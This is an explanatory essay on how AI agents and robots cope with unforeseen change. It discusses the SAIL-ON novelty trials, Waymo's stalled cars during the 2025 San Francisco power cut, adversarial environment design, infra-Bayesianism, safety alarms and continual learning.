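If an agent gains 1 point from a meal and loses 10,000 by dying, eating a new species is worthwhile only if the chance that it is poisonous is below about 0.01%. Experience with 300 similar species, all edible, would put that chance below about 1% at best, and only if the new species came from the same distribution as the others.

A defender of ordinary probability could accept all of this without a separate concept of Knightian uncertainty, because an agent that allowed for its own ignorance would put the chance of poison well above 0.01% and refuse the mushroom. But the agent would first have to recognise that the species is new. If the only visible difference is in the gills, a network that receives just cap size and thickness can't detect it.

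Lehman and colleagues add that recognising a situation as new isn't enough to know how to handle it. Caution is easy with an unfamiliar mushroom, because leaving it alone means missing one meal, but a car that stops because it doesn't understand a junction may block an ambulance.

### Anticipation and selection

Lehman and colleagues call the usual procedure "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect varied problems, add others they imagine might arise, train a single policy until it stops improving, then deploy it, hoping that it will generalise. Under the alternative, "diversify-and-filter", many different solutions are in use at once. New problems eliminate some of them, and the survivors produce new variants. Evolution, science and market competition largely work like this. Each species is in effect a bet on the future, and because species form part of one another's environment, each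 new adaptation creates new problems for others.

The delivery company could try this by running 20 robot designs, retiring those that fail and developing new versions of the rest. Nobody would have to predict the drones. Some designs might happen to cope with them, perhaps because they slow down near anything that moves.

The main evidence that such a process produces robustness comes from nature. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly through waters far outside the conditions they had evolved in. But the mussels are a selected sample, because people noticed them for flourishing and overlooked the creatures that died on similar voyages.

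Long survival can also be luck. If 1,000 lineages each have an even chance of surviving each catastrophe, about one of them will survive ten in a row, and its chance of surviving the eleventh is still one half. Selection has more effect when lineages differ in hardiness. If half of them survive each catastrophe with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5, then after ten catastrophes more than 99% of the survivors will be the hardier ones.

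Diversify-and-filter helps with the eleventh catastrophe only if the same qualities still matter. Lehman and colleagues note that trilobites flourished for over 200 million years, then declined as better-adapted predators such as early jawed fish appeared. In the toy model of evolution by Ebtekar and colleagues, where every possible function was equally common at the start, selection on past inputs did not improve survival on new ones. The method therefore also depends on the future resembling the past, although the resemblance can be looser, because a general quality such as caution may help against very different threats. It also requires many failures. Evolution filters out poorly adapted organisms through their deaths, and a company can't let robots fail in customers' buildings on anything like that scale.

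Lehman and colleagues call scaling an incredibly powerful paradigm and describe the failures of current models as a moving target. They also concede that very broad training data covers many everyday situations. In January 2025, they cited the early ARC puzzles, which language models had only recently begun to solve, as a sign of the blind spot. That evidence is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has completed the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although a player of those games knows from the start that the rules are unknown.

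### Games whose rules change without warning

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, propose games whose transitions, rewards, actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point, without notice to the player. They call these games of Knightian uncertainty. For example, the rook might start to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game. More drastically, a backgammon player might have to switch to draughts with the remaining pieces, without ever having seen draughts. The player doesn't know which game is in progress or even which games are possible.

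One proposed benchmark has two stages. An agent that has learned standard chess would first play variants with shuffled starting positions, different board sizes or new pieces. After training on such variants, it would have to play poker and backgammon. It would see only about five to ten demonstrations of each new game and would have no model of the rules to use for searching ahead.

How new a game is depends on the learner's earlier training. Poker is unfamiliar to a program that has only played chess, but a language model has probably read the rules of both. Published test games would also stop being unforeseen as soon as developers trained on them.

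Research on such problems is called open-world learning. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues describe its goal as machines that can detect, characterise and adapt to structurally unexpected changes in their environment. They distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning, and argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile. An antifragile robot gets through a power cut with little loss, as a robust one does, but also handles the next power cut better, as the immune system does with infections.

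*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) adds that the change must be sudden and unannounced, and that the agent must adapt by itself, quickly and with little experience. This excludes the usual practice of self-driving car developers, who deal with new problems by collecting data from the whole fleet, retraining the software and sending out a new version.

### Hidden changes in the SAIL-ON programme

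Someone has to think of an unforeseen problem before an agent can be tested on it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, dealt with this in its SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, by having ten teams design agents and six other teams evaluate them. The evaluators changed the simulated worlds in ways they kept secret from the designers, and called these changes novelties.

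The worlds included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and a pole-balancing task. The programme sorted novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. For example, the board might gain extra columns, the rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, or captured pieces might re-enter the game after a delay. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types in three worlds and an additional military one.

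An agent first learned the ordinary version of a game. A trial then began with ordinary games, and at a point unknown to the agent the evaluators introduced a novelty. A baseline agent, which had no means of adapting to novelty, went through the same sequence. For detection, the evaluators counted the trials in which the agent reported a change after it had happened and not before, and how many games it needed to notice. They measured its reaction in two ways:

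reaction performance = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before the change

task improvement = agent's score after / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 40% after it, and the adaptive agent wins 60% after it. The reaction performance is 0.75, so the agent hasn't regained the baseline's original level, though the change may have made the game harder for anyone. The task improvement is 0.6, where 0.5 would mean the agent did no better than the baseline. The evaluators also calculated both measures for only the first tenth of the games after the change, when an agent has had little time to learn.

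Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report their Monopoly agent's results from one of these independent evaluations. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents, with one novelty that began in some game and stayed for the rest of the trial. Without a novelty, the agent won 76% of its games.

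| Novelty | Difficulty | Trials with correct detection | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object or action | Easy | 40% | 71% |
| | Medium | 47% | 65% |
| | Hard | 48% | 29% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | Easy | 90% | 70% |
| | Medium | 90% | 94% |
| | Hard | 75% | 62% |
| Changed arrangement of the board | Easy | 52% | 75% |
| | Medium | 32% | 78% |
| | Hard | 32% | 82% |

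Four equally good players would each win 25% of the games, so the hard new objects and actions removed nearly all of the agent's advantage. The best competing agent won 43% in the same condition. After hard rearrangements of the board, the agent won 82% of its games, although it correctly detected the change in only about a third of the trials.

The agent's design probably explains this. Before each move, it estimates how good the resulting position would be from the current rents, dice probabilities and property locations. It reads many of these values directly from the game, so rearranging the board only changes the inputs to its calculation. That calculation may not account for a new kind of action. Across the whole programme, Holder and colleagues likewise found that reacting well to a novelty did not directly depend on detecting it accurately. Agents that could also characterise the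 novelty did not adapt significantly better.

Later work on Monopoly relied more on explicit reasoning. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that records when each action is possible and what effects it should have. If the board differs from what the agent predicted, or an action fails although its conditions hold, the agent infers that something has changed and revises the record before planning again. For example, it might discover that players can now stay in jail for a fee. The paper reports high rates of detection and adaptation in a third party's evaluation. Monopoly suits this method because it is possible to write down all its ordinary rules, which would be impossible for a busy street.

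People still did far better than the agents in physical tasks. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) applied eight novelties to five kinds of task in Angry Birds, where the player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs. They designed each task so that the player had to deal with the novelty to solve it, and tested human players and 11 agents. Some agents that did well on ordinary tasks did significantly worse with a novelty, and those that could adapt typically did so more slowly than people. Holder and colleagues report the same conclusion from a later version of the study.

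It is debatable how unforeseen these novelties were. The designers of the Monopoly agents did not know which change to the game was coming, but the programme had published general types of novelty. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, which describes the Monopoly simulator, reports that the evaluators periodically released small sets of used novelties to help the teams prepare for the next round. Gopalakrishnan's agent performed well after many changes to features its designers had made adjustable, and worst on hard novelties that added something new. This result comes from only one agent, but it fits the view that agents are robust to roughly the changes their designers anticipated.

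*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) explains that the evaluators did not publish the novelty generator they used because an agent's reaction to an unanticipated change is the best available substitute for its reaction in the open world. Holder and colleagues admit that this secrecy makes the results difficult for peer reviewers to verify, but consider it essential.

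The SAIL-ON agents predate today's general-purpose models, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems could do. The design of the trials is still useful because it tests whether a player notices when a rule it has relied on for many games stops holding, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were affected at one point. Driverless taxis operated by Waymo stopped mid-journey and disrupted traffic. Videos on social media showed several standing in the street with their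 hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats such a junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. A car may occasionally send a request for confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

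That Saturday, by the company's count, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But the requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog. Some cars had to wait for a response, which added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but invented figures show how such a backlog can form. Suppose the company can answer 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, one request arrives each minute, and the car gets its answer almost at once. If 12 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits 12 minutes for an answer.

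Each car in this example may behave as it did in testing, with the same probability of asking for help at a dark signal. Only the number of cars asking at once has changed, and a simulation of a single car would not include that. Almost a year before the outage, Lehman and colleagues warned that developers train one policy but deploy many copies of it, so hundreds of self-driving cars could fail on the same day in the same rare weather. A good average would not reveal the problem, because if cars got stuck at just 1% of dark signals, 7,000 successful crossings would still come with about 70 blockages.

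As the outage continued and officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended its service in the area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it was revising the confirmation checks to suit the current size of its operations, and would improve its emergency procedures and training for first responders.

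Power cuts are foreseeable, and Waymo had a rule for dark signals and experience of smaller outages. Multiplying the number of cars by the rate of requests could have predicted the backlog. The preparations apparently did not cover the combination of a very large outage, a large fleet and a limited capacity to answer requests. Combinations are hard to list because there are so many. Thirty possible disturbances form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

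People stopped the cars, worked out what had gone wrong and changed the software, so the recovery was another round of anticipate-and-train rather than open-world adaptation as Holder and colleagues define it. Information about power cuts should help in the next power cut. The revised confirmation checks might also help in a flood or an earthquake, if they prevent a backlog when many cars hesitate at once.

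## Methods that do not assume a fixed distribution

A company that doesn't know which distribution its future problems will come from can look for a policy that works under many distributions, watch the robot for signs of trouble and stop it in time, or let the robot keep learning in the customer's building. None of these methods assumes a fixed distribution, but each needs some other assumption instead.

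### Guarantees for every nearby distribution

Majumdar and colleagues extended their PAC-Bayes bound to cover every distribution *q* whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution *p* is at most a chosen number *B*. This divergence compares distributions over environments rather than over policies.

The calculation has two steps. The ordinary bound first gives an upper limit *c* on the failure rate under *p*. The failure rate *c*′ under any *q* in the set then has to satisfy

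*c*′ · ln(*c*′/*c*) + (1 − *c*′) · ln((1 − *c*′)/(1 − *c*)) ≤ *B*

The left side is the same divergence applied to only two outcomes, failure and success. Grouping environments this way can't increase the divergence, so the left side is also at most *B*. For the delivery robot, the value of *B* that Majumdar and colleagues used, 0.0819, raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 4.5%.

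They tested the method on their simulated vehicle, which had to avoid cylinders. The training environments favoured thin cylinders, and the average radius in the test environments was 11 centimetres larger. After training in 5,000 environments, the vehicle had a guaranteed success rate of 80.3% under every distribution in the set, and it succeeded in about 91.8% of the test environments. Training on the test distribution gave a guarantee of 89.0% and a measured rate of about 92.1%. Extending the guarantee to the whole set therefore lowered it by almost nine percentage points but hardly changed the measured performance.

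The researchers could calculate *B* because they had written both distributions. A company doesn't know *q*, so it has to guess *B*. No finite guess covers environments that *p* never produces. If *q* gives any probability to a warehouse with drones and *p* gives it none, the divergence is infinite.

Another way to define the set is through the hardest environments. If a robot earns 60 on average in the worst tenth of its warehouses, it earns at least 60 on average under every distribution that makes no warehouse more than ten times as common as *p* does. To train for this, the company must find the worst tenth, which normally means running the robot in many warehouses. Qu and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that avoids most of these runs. A second model learns to predict an environment's difficulty from its physical parameters, and it screens up to 64 candidates for every one used in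 training. Choosing only the hardest candidates tends to produce a batch of near-duplicates, so the method also rewards variety. Qu and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, but all the candidates still come from *p*.

### An adversary that builds the training environments

The company may be unwilling to name even an approximate *p*. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, connect this situation to decision theory, which has several rules for choosing without probabilities. Suppose a robot must settle on a speed before it can see whether a warehouse is open or cluttered:

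| Policy | Open | Cluttered | Average | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Moderate | 80 | 10 | 45 | 10 | 20 |
| Slow | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Best score available | 100 | 30 | | | |

Domain randomisation treats both warehouses as equally likely, which favours the fast policy. Maximising the worst score favours the slow policy, which gives up 70 points in every open warehouse. Minimising the largest regret, the shortfall from the best available score, favours the moderate policy.

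Researchers had already trained agents against an adversary that builds environments to make the agent's score as low as possible. In a warehouse, such an adversary can wall off the shelf, so every policy scores zero and the robot learns nothing. Regret in that warehouse is also zero, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary rewarded for high regret gains nothing by building it.

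The difficulty is that nobody knows the best available score in a newly generated environment. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, in a method called PAIRED:

1. The adversary, itself a neural network, sets the free parameters of an environment. In the maze experiments it placed the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one.
2. The protagonist, which is the agent the developers want to use, makes several attempts at the environment. So does a second agent, the antagonist.
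3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Training adjusts the protagonist to lower this number, and the antagonist and the adversary to raise it. Then the adversary builds another environment.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes each agent as maximising its own score. Within a given environment this amounts to the same thing, because neither agent's score depends on what the other does.

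Suppose the protagonist in the table starts out driving fast. The antagonist can't beat it in an open warehouse, but a slow antagonist leads by 30 in a cluttered one, so the adversary builds cluttered warehouses. If the protagonist then learns to drive slowly everywhere, a fast antagonist leads by 70 in open warehouses, and the adversary switches to those. The process can settle when the protagonist drives at moderate speed and the adversary builds open warehouses about 30% of the time. The antagonist then leads by 20 in either type of warehouse, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the mixture, and the protagonist would do worse at either of the other speeds.

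Such a standoff is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Training may never reach one, but Dennis and colleagues prove that if it does, and the adversary and the antagonist together are doing the best they can against the protagonist, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as low as possible.

When a task has a clear difference between success and failure, minimax regret provably selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if one exists. Suppose successes earn between 80 and 100 and failures between 0 and 10. A policy that succeeds wherever possible never has a regret above 20. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least 70 there, so it cannot minimise the maximum regret. Optimising an average over environments might still select that policy if the environment where it fails were rare.

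The method also makes training gradually harder. If the score includes a bonus for speed, the antagonist scores higher in a short maze than in a long one. The adversary is therefore rewarded most for the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, and has to find harder ones as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents in mazes designed by people. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a score-minimising adversary and 0% for those trained with domain randomisation. In a harder one called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. PAIRED's adversary could build mazes without being given a definition of a maze because the designers let it place obstacles anywhere. It could not add moving obstacles because no free parameter allowed for them.

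### Regret that no policy can remove

Minimising the worst regret can also stop learning too early. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other, and the agent earns +1 for the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can only guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1. The adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where the agent can earn at most 0.9. It will build only T-mazes, since they have the highest regret, so the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. Minimax regret does not penalise this failure, because the worst regret is 1 either way.

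ReMiDi, an algorithm by Beukman and colleagues, trains an agent in stages. It first uses the usual adversary. It then fixes the agent's behaviour for every sequence of observations that could occur in the levels used so far, and starts a new adversary that must choose from the remaining levels. Repeating this never raises the worst regret overall, and can lower it among the remaining levels.

In one experiment, the agent had to choose the one correct lever out of 64. On some levels it could see which lever was correct, and on others it had to guess, with stakes ten times as high. A standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on the guessing levels, and its agent kept guessing even when the correct lever was visible. The ReMiDi agent did equally well at guessing and always pulled the correct lever when it was visible. In a simulated walking task, the standard method scored 126 and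 ReMiDi scored 344.

Beukman and colleagues say they designed these experiments to contain regret that can't be removed, and that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Their guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and the algorithm requires a way to determine which sequences of observations were possible in earlier levels, which would be hard for a delivery robot working from camera images.

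### Decisions with a set of probabilities

A designer who knows something about the probabilities, though not their exact values, can use a set of distributions directly. For each policy, the designer calculates the lowest expected return under any distribution in the set, then picks the policy for which this is highest:

max over π of [ min over *q* in the set of J(π, *q*) ]

Suppose the route past the loading dock is blocked on between 10% and 40% of shifts. The robot earns 100 points if the route is clear and 20 if it is blocked, so its expected return is between 68 and 92. A longer route always earns 70. Under a worst-case rule, the robot takes the longer route, because 70 is more than 68. If the dock is blocked on only 10% of shifts, the robot gives up an average of 22 points per shift by doing so. If the range were 10% to 35%, the lowest expected return past the dock would be 72 and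 the robot would go that way, so the choice depends on where the upper limit is set.

Li, Fei and Fei (2025), in *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty*, work out this kind of rule for systems that change continuously under random disturbances of unknown strength. The agent knows only lower and upper limits on the variance. To set these limits from data, they divide past measurements into batches, calculate the variance in each, and take the smallest and the largest. A disturbance stronger than any in the records therefore falls outside the limits, even though the agent is supposed to face uncertainty it can't quantify.

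Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, applies the same idea to learning. An ordinary Bayesian learner considers a list of hypotheses, each giving probabilities for everything the agent might observe. If none of them is true, the usual guarantees no longer hold. Suppose every hypothesis treats whether each day is busy or quiet as an independent coin toss. A policy could perform well under all of them and still do something absurd once busy and quiet days have alternated perfectly for a month, because the hypotheses make such a month so unlikely that the absurd behaviour hardly lowers the expected return. But a real warehouse with deliveries every second day would produce such a month from the start.

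An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, can be partial. It might put the probability that the robot skids on the ramp between 1% and 5% and leave the rest of the building unspecified. The theory evaluates a policy as though an opponent who knows the policy in advance will choose the worst behaviour the law permits. An agent learns if, over a long life, its return approaches the best achievable against this opponent, whichever law in its list is true. Theorists have proved that this is possible for several broad families of laws, including some with finitely many hidden states where the agent can always return to a state it has left. A law that specifies what happens on every second day and leaves the other days open could rule out much of the absurd behaviour in the example.

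Assuming an opponent weakens the guarantee after unexpected good luck. Suppose a robot's deliveries go much better than any of its laws can explain. The theory treats this as practically impossible, because an opponent able to spoil the deliveries would have done so. What the policy does afterwards therefore barely affects its measured regret, and the guarantee allows it to behave foolishly. A richer list of laws reduces the problem, but someone has to write a list that explains most of the good things that happen in a real building.

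### Noticing danger before it happens

Developers can have the agent recognise situations it cannot handle safely and hand over to something safer, instead of preparing a policy for every distribution in a set. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested two such safeguards in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They began with five-by-five grids, each containing a goal and one square of lava. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and stepping on the lava as a catastrophe. A standard agent trained on 1,000 grids still stepped on lava in new ones.

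One safeguard was an ensemble of nine networks, trained separately from different random starting points. The agent averaged their estimates of each action's value, so if one network mistakenly rated a step into the lava highly, the other eight usually outweighed it. The other safeguard was a blocker, a separate network that learned from the catastrophes in training to recognise dangerous actions. If the blocker classified the agent's preferred action as dangerous, the agent tried its next choice, and if no action passed, the episode ended. Both safeguards reduced catastrophes significantly. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new grids than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker also stopped harmless moves.

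In a simplified version of CoinRun, where lava was the only hazard, ensembles of five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference from the grid results. In the grids, the dangerous step is one move away from the lava, but in CoinRun the agent jumps, and once it is above the lava it can no longer avoid it.

They then tested whether the ensemble could at least warn of a catastrophe. Each of the five agents estimates how much reward is still to come, and a low average or wide disagreement suggests a catastrophe is likely. On 1,000 new levels, considering disagreement as well as the average improved predictions of a catastrophe in the next step when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less with 25 training levels, and less for catastrophes up to ten steps ahead. This limits the warning's use for calling a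 person, who would need more than one step's notice.

The new levels also came from the same distribution as the training levels. In an unfamiliar kind of environment, all five agents might make the same mistake, and disagreement between them would then not reveal the gap in their training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agents still ran to the right, and five such agents would probably all have done the same.

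### Alarms and gradual release

A company can also look for unfamiliar conditions directly. It gives each shift a strangeness score, such as the average distance between the robot's camera images and the nearest ones in its records, and compares a new shift with 999 ordinary ones. If it raises an alarm whenever the new score is among the ten highest of the 1,000, an ordinary shift will trigger a false alarm 1% of the time. The method works with any score, but it can detect only what the score measures, so a score based on camera images may miss a slippery floor.

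Most alarms will be false if danger is rare. Suppose 1 shift in 1,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 90% of the dangerous shifts but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 shifts it will raise about 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Somebody has to respond to every alarm, and as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut, unusual conditions can produce many requests at once.

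Monitoring failures avoids the need to define strangeness. Suppose the company wants to know as soon as possible if the failure rate has risen above 2%. It could test this after every building, but with enough tests an unlucky run would eventually trigger a false alarm. A method called testing by betting solves this problem. The company opens an imaginary account with £1. It multiplies the balance by 5 after a building where the robot fails and by 0.918 after a success. At a failure rate of 2% the balance stays level on average, because

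0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 ≈ 1

and at lower rates it tends to shrink. The chance that it ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the company looks. Three failures in the first 24 buildings are enough to reach it.

This alarm doesn't require a fixed distribution or a fixed policy. The buildings may change and the robot may learn, as long as the chance of failure in each building, given everything that happened before, is at most 2%. However, the alarm reacts more slowly after a good record. If the failure rate rises to 10% at the start, the alarm typically takes about 36 buildings. If the rise comes after 100 successes, the balance has fallen to a fiftieth of a penny and the alarm takes nearly 140 more. The company can open a new account every few months to limit this delay, but each one has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

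All of these alarms rely on failures in real buildings, so the company should limit how many can happen before it reacts. If it releases a robot with a 20% failure rate to 1,000 customers at once, about 200 will have a failure. If it starts with 10, it should expect about two failures and has an 89% chance of seeing at least one. If it sees none, it can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 26%, so it might expand to 100 buildings next and then to 1,000. At each stage the company recalculates this upper bound, giving more weight to recent results if conditions are drifting.

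A gradual release relies on early customers resembling later ones. A release to ten buildings in June provides no information about performance on icy loading ramps. Some failures, such as a backlog of requests for help, also appear only with a large fleet.

### Agents that keep learning

When an alarm sounds, engineers can retrain the robot, or the robot can adjust itself as it works. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) argue for the second approach in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*. They hypothesise that in many decision problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't fully represent it, however long it trains. For example, a robot that can remember 50 shelves in a warehouse of 5,000 might do best to keep track of the shelves in today's orders and replace them tomorrow. From the robot's point of view,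 the problem keeps changing even if the warehouse and the pattern of orders stay the same. A small agent that keeps learning can then outperform the best fixed policy of the same size.

Standard neural networks are bad at learning when the tasks keep changing. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs. Although the tasks didn't get harder, the network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves. The researchers tested the network only on the task it had just practised, so forgetting old tasks doesn't explain the decline. They saw a similar decline in a simulated four-legged robot when they repeatedly changed the friction of the ground.

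A small change to the algorithm largely prevented the decline in the network's ability to learn. The modified algorithm occasionally resets a tiny fraction of the network's units, chosen from the least useful, to new random values. This restores some of the variety that the network had at the start. The result shows that the ability to keep learning has to be maintained deliberately. The decline takes hundreds of changes to develop, so a company that tests its robot's adaptation over one week could easily miss it.

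In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Michael Bowling and Esraa Elelimy (2025) argue that the field's theory needs rebuilding. They object to four of its habits: describing the world as a Markov decision process, treating a finished policy as the goal, measuring success by the expected sum of rewards, and testing in episodes that start afresh. In their alternative, the agent has a single history that never repeats. They judge it by whether particular changes to its behaviour would have improved its results, given the situations it actually reached. This measure needs no distribution over environments, but someone still has to decide which changes to consider. Bowling and Elelimy propose only a framework, and don't claim to have an agent that performs well under it.

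Large models can already learn from use to some extent, as SIMA 2 did when it practised in ASKA. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues trained a language model to write its own study notes about a new text and then update its weights on them. After an update, the model answered more questions about the text correctly, but as updates accumulated, it got worse at questions about earlier texts.

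Whether learning after deployment is worthwhile depends on how often conditions change. Suppose a robot loses 40 points by experimenting each time the layout changes, then scores 5 more points per shift than a robot that never adapts. It needs eight shifts to make up the loss, so if the layout changes every five shifts, the robot that never adapts scores higher overall.

Feedback must also arrive before the mistake has been repeated too often. A robot that drops a parcel can correct its grip on the next one. But if a robot stacks 50 pallets a day and a shelf it overloads takes two months to collapse, it will have stacked about 3,000 pallets before it has any evidence of the error.

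A robot cannot learn from a mistake that destroys it. For example, suppose two buildings look the same from outside, but in the first the left door leads to the shelves and the right door to an open lift shaft, while in the second the doors are reversed. A robot that picks the left door with probability *x* is destroyed with probability 1 − *x* in the first building and *x* in the second. Its chance of destruction is therefore at least 50% in one of them. No learning algorithm can lower that figure, because the robot can't find out which door is safe until it has gone through one. It needs information from another source, such as a sign, a sensor that can see through the door, or a person it can ask.
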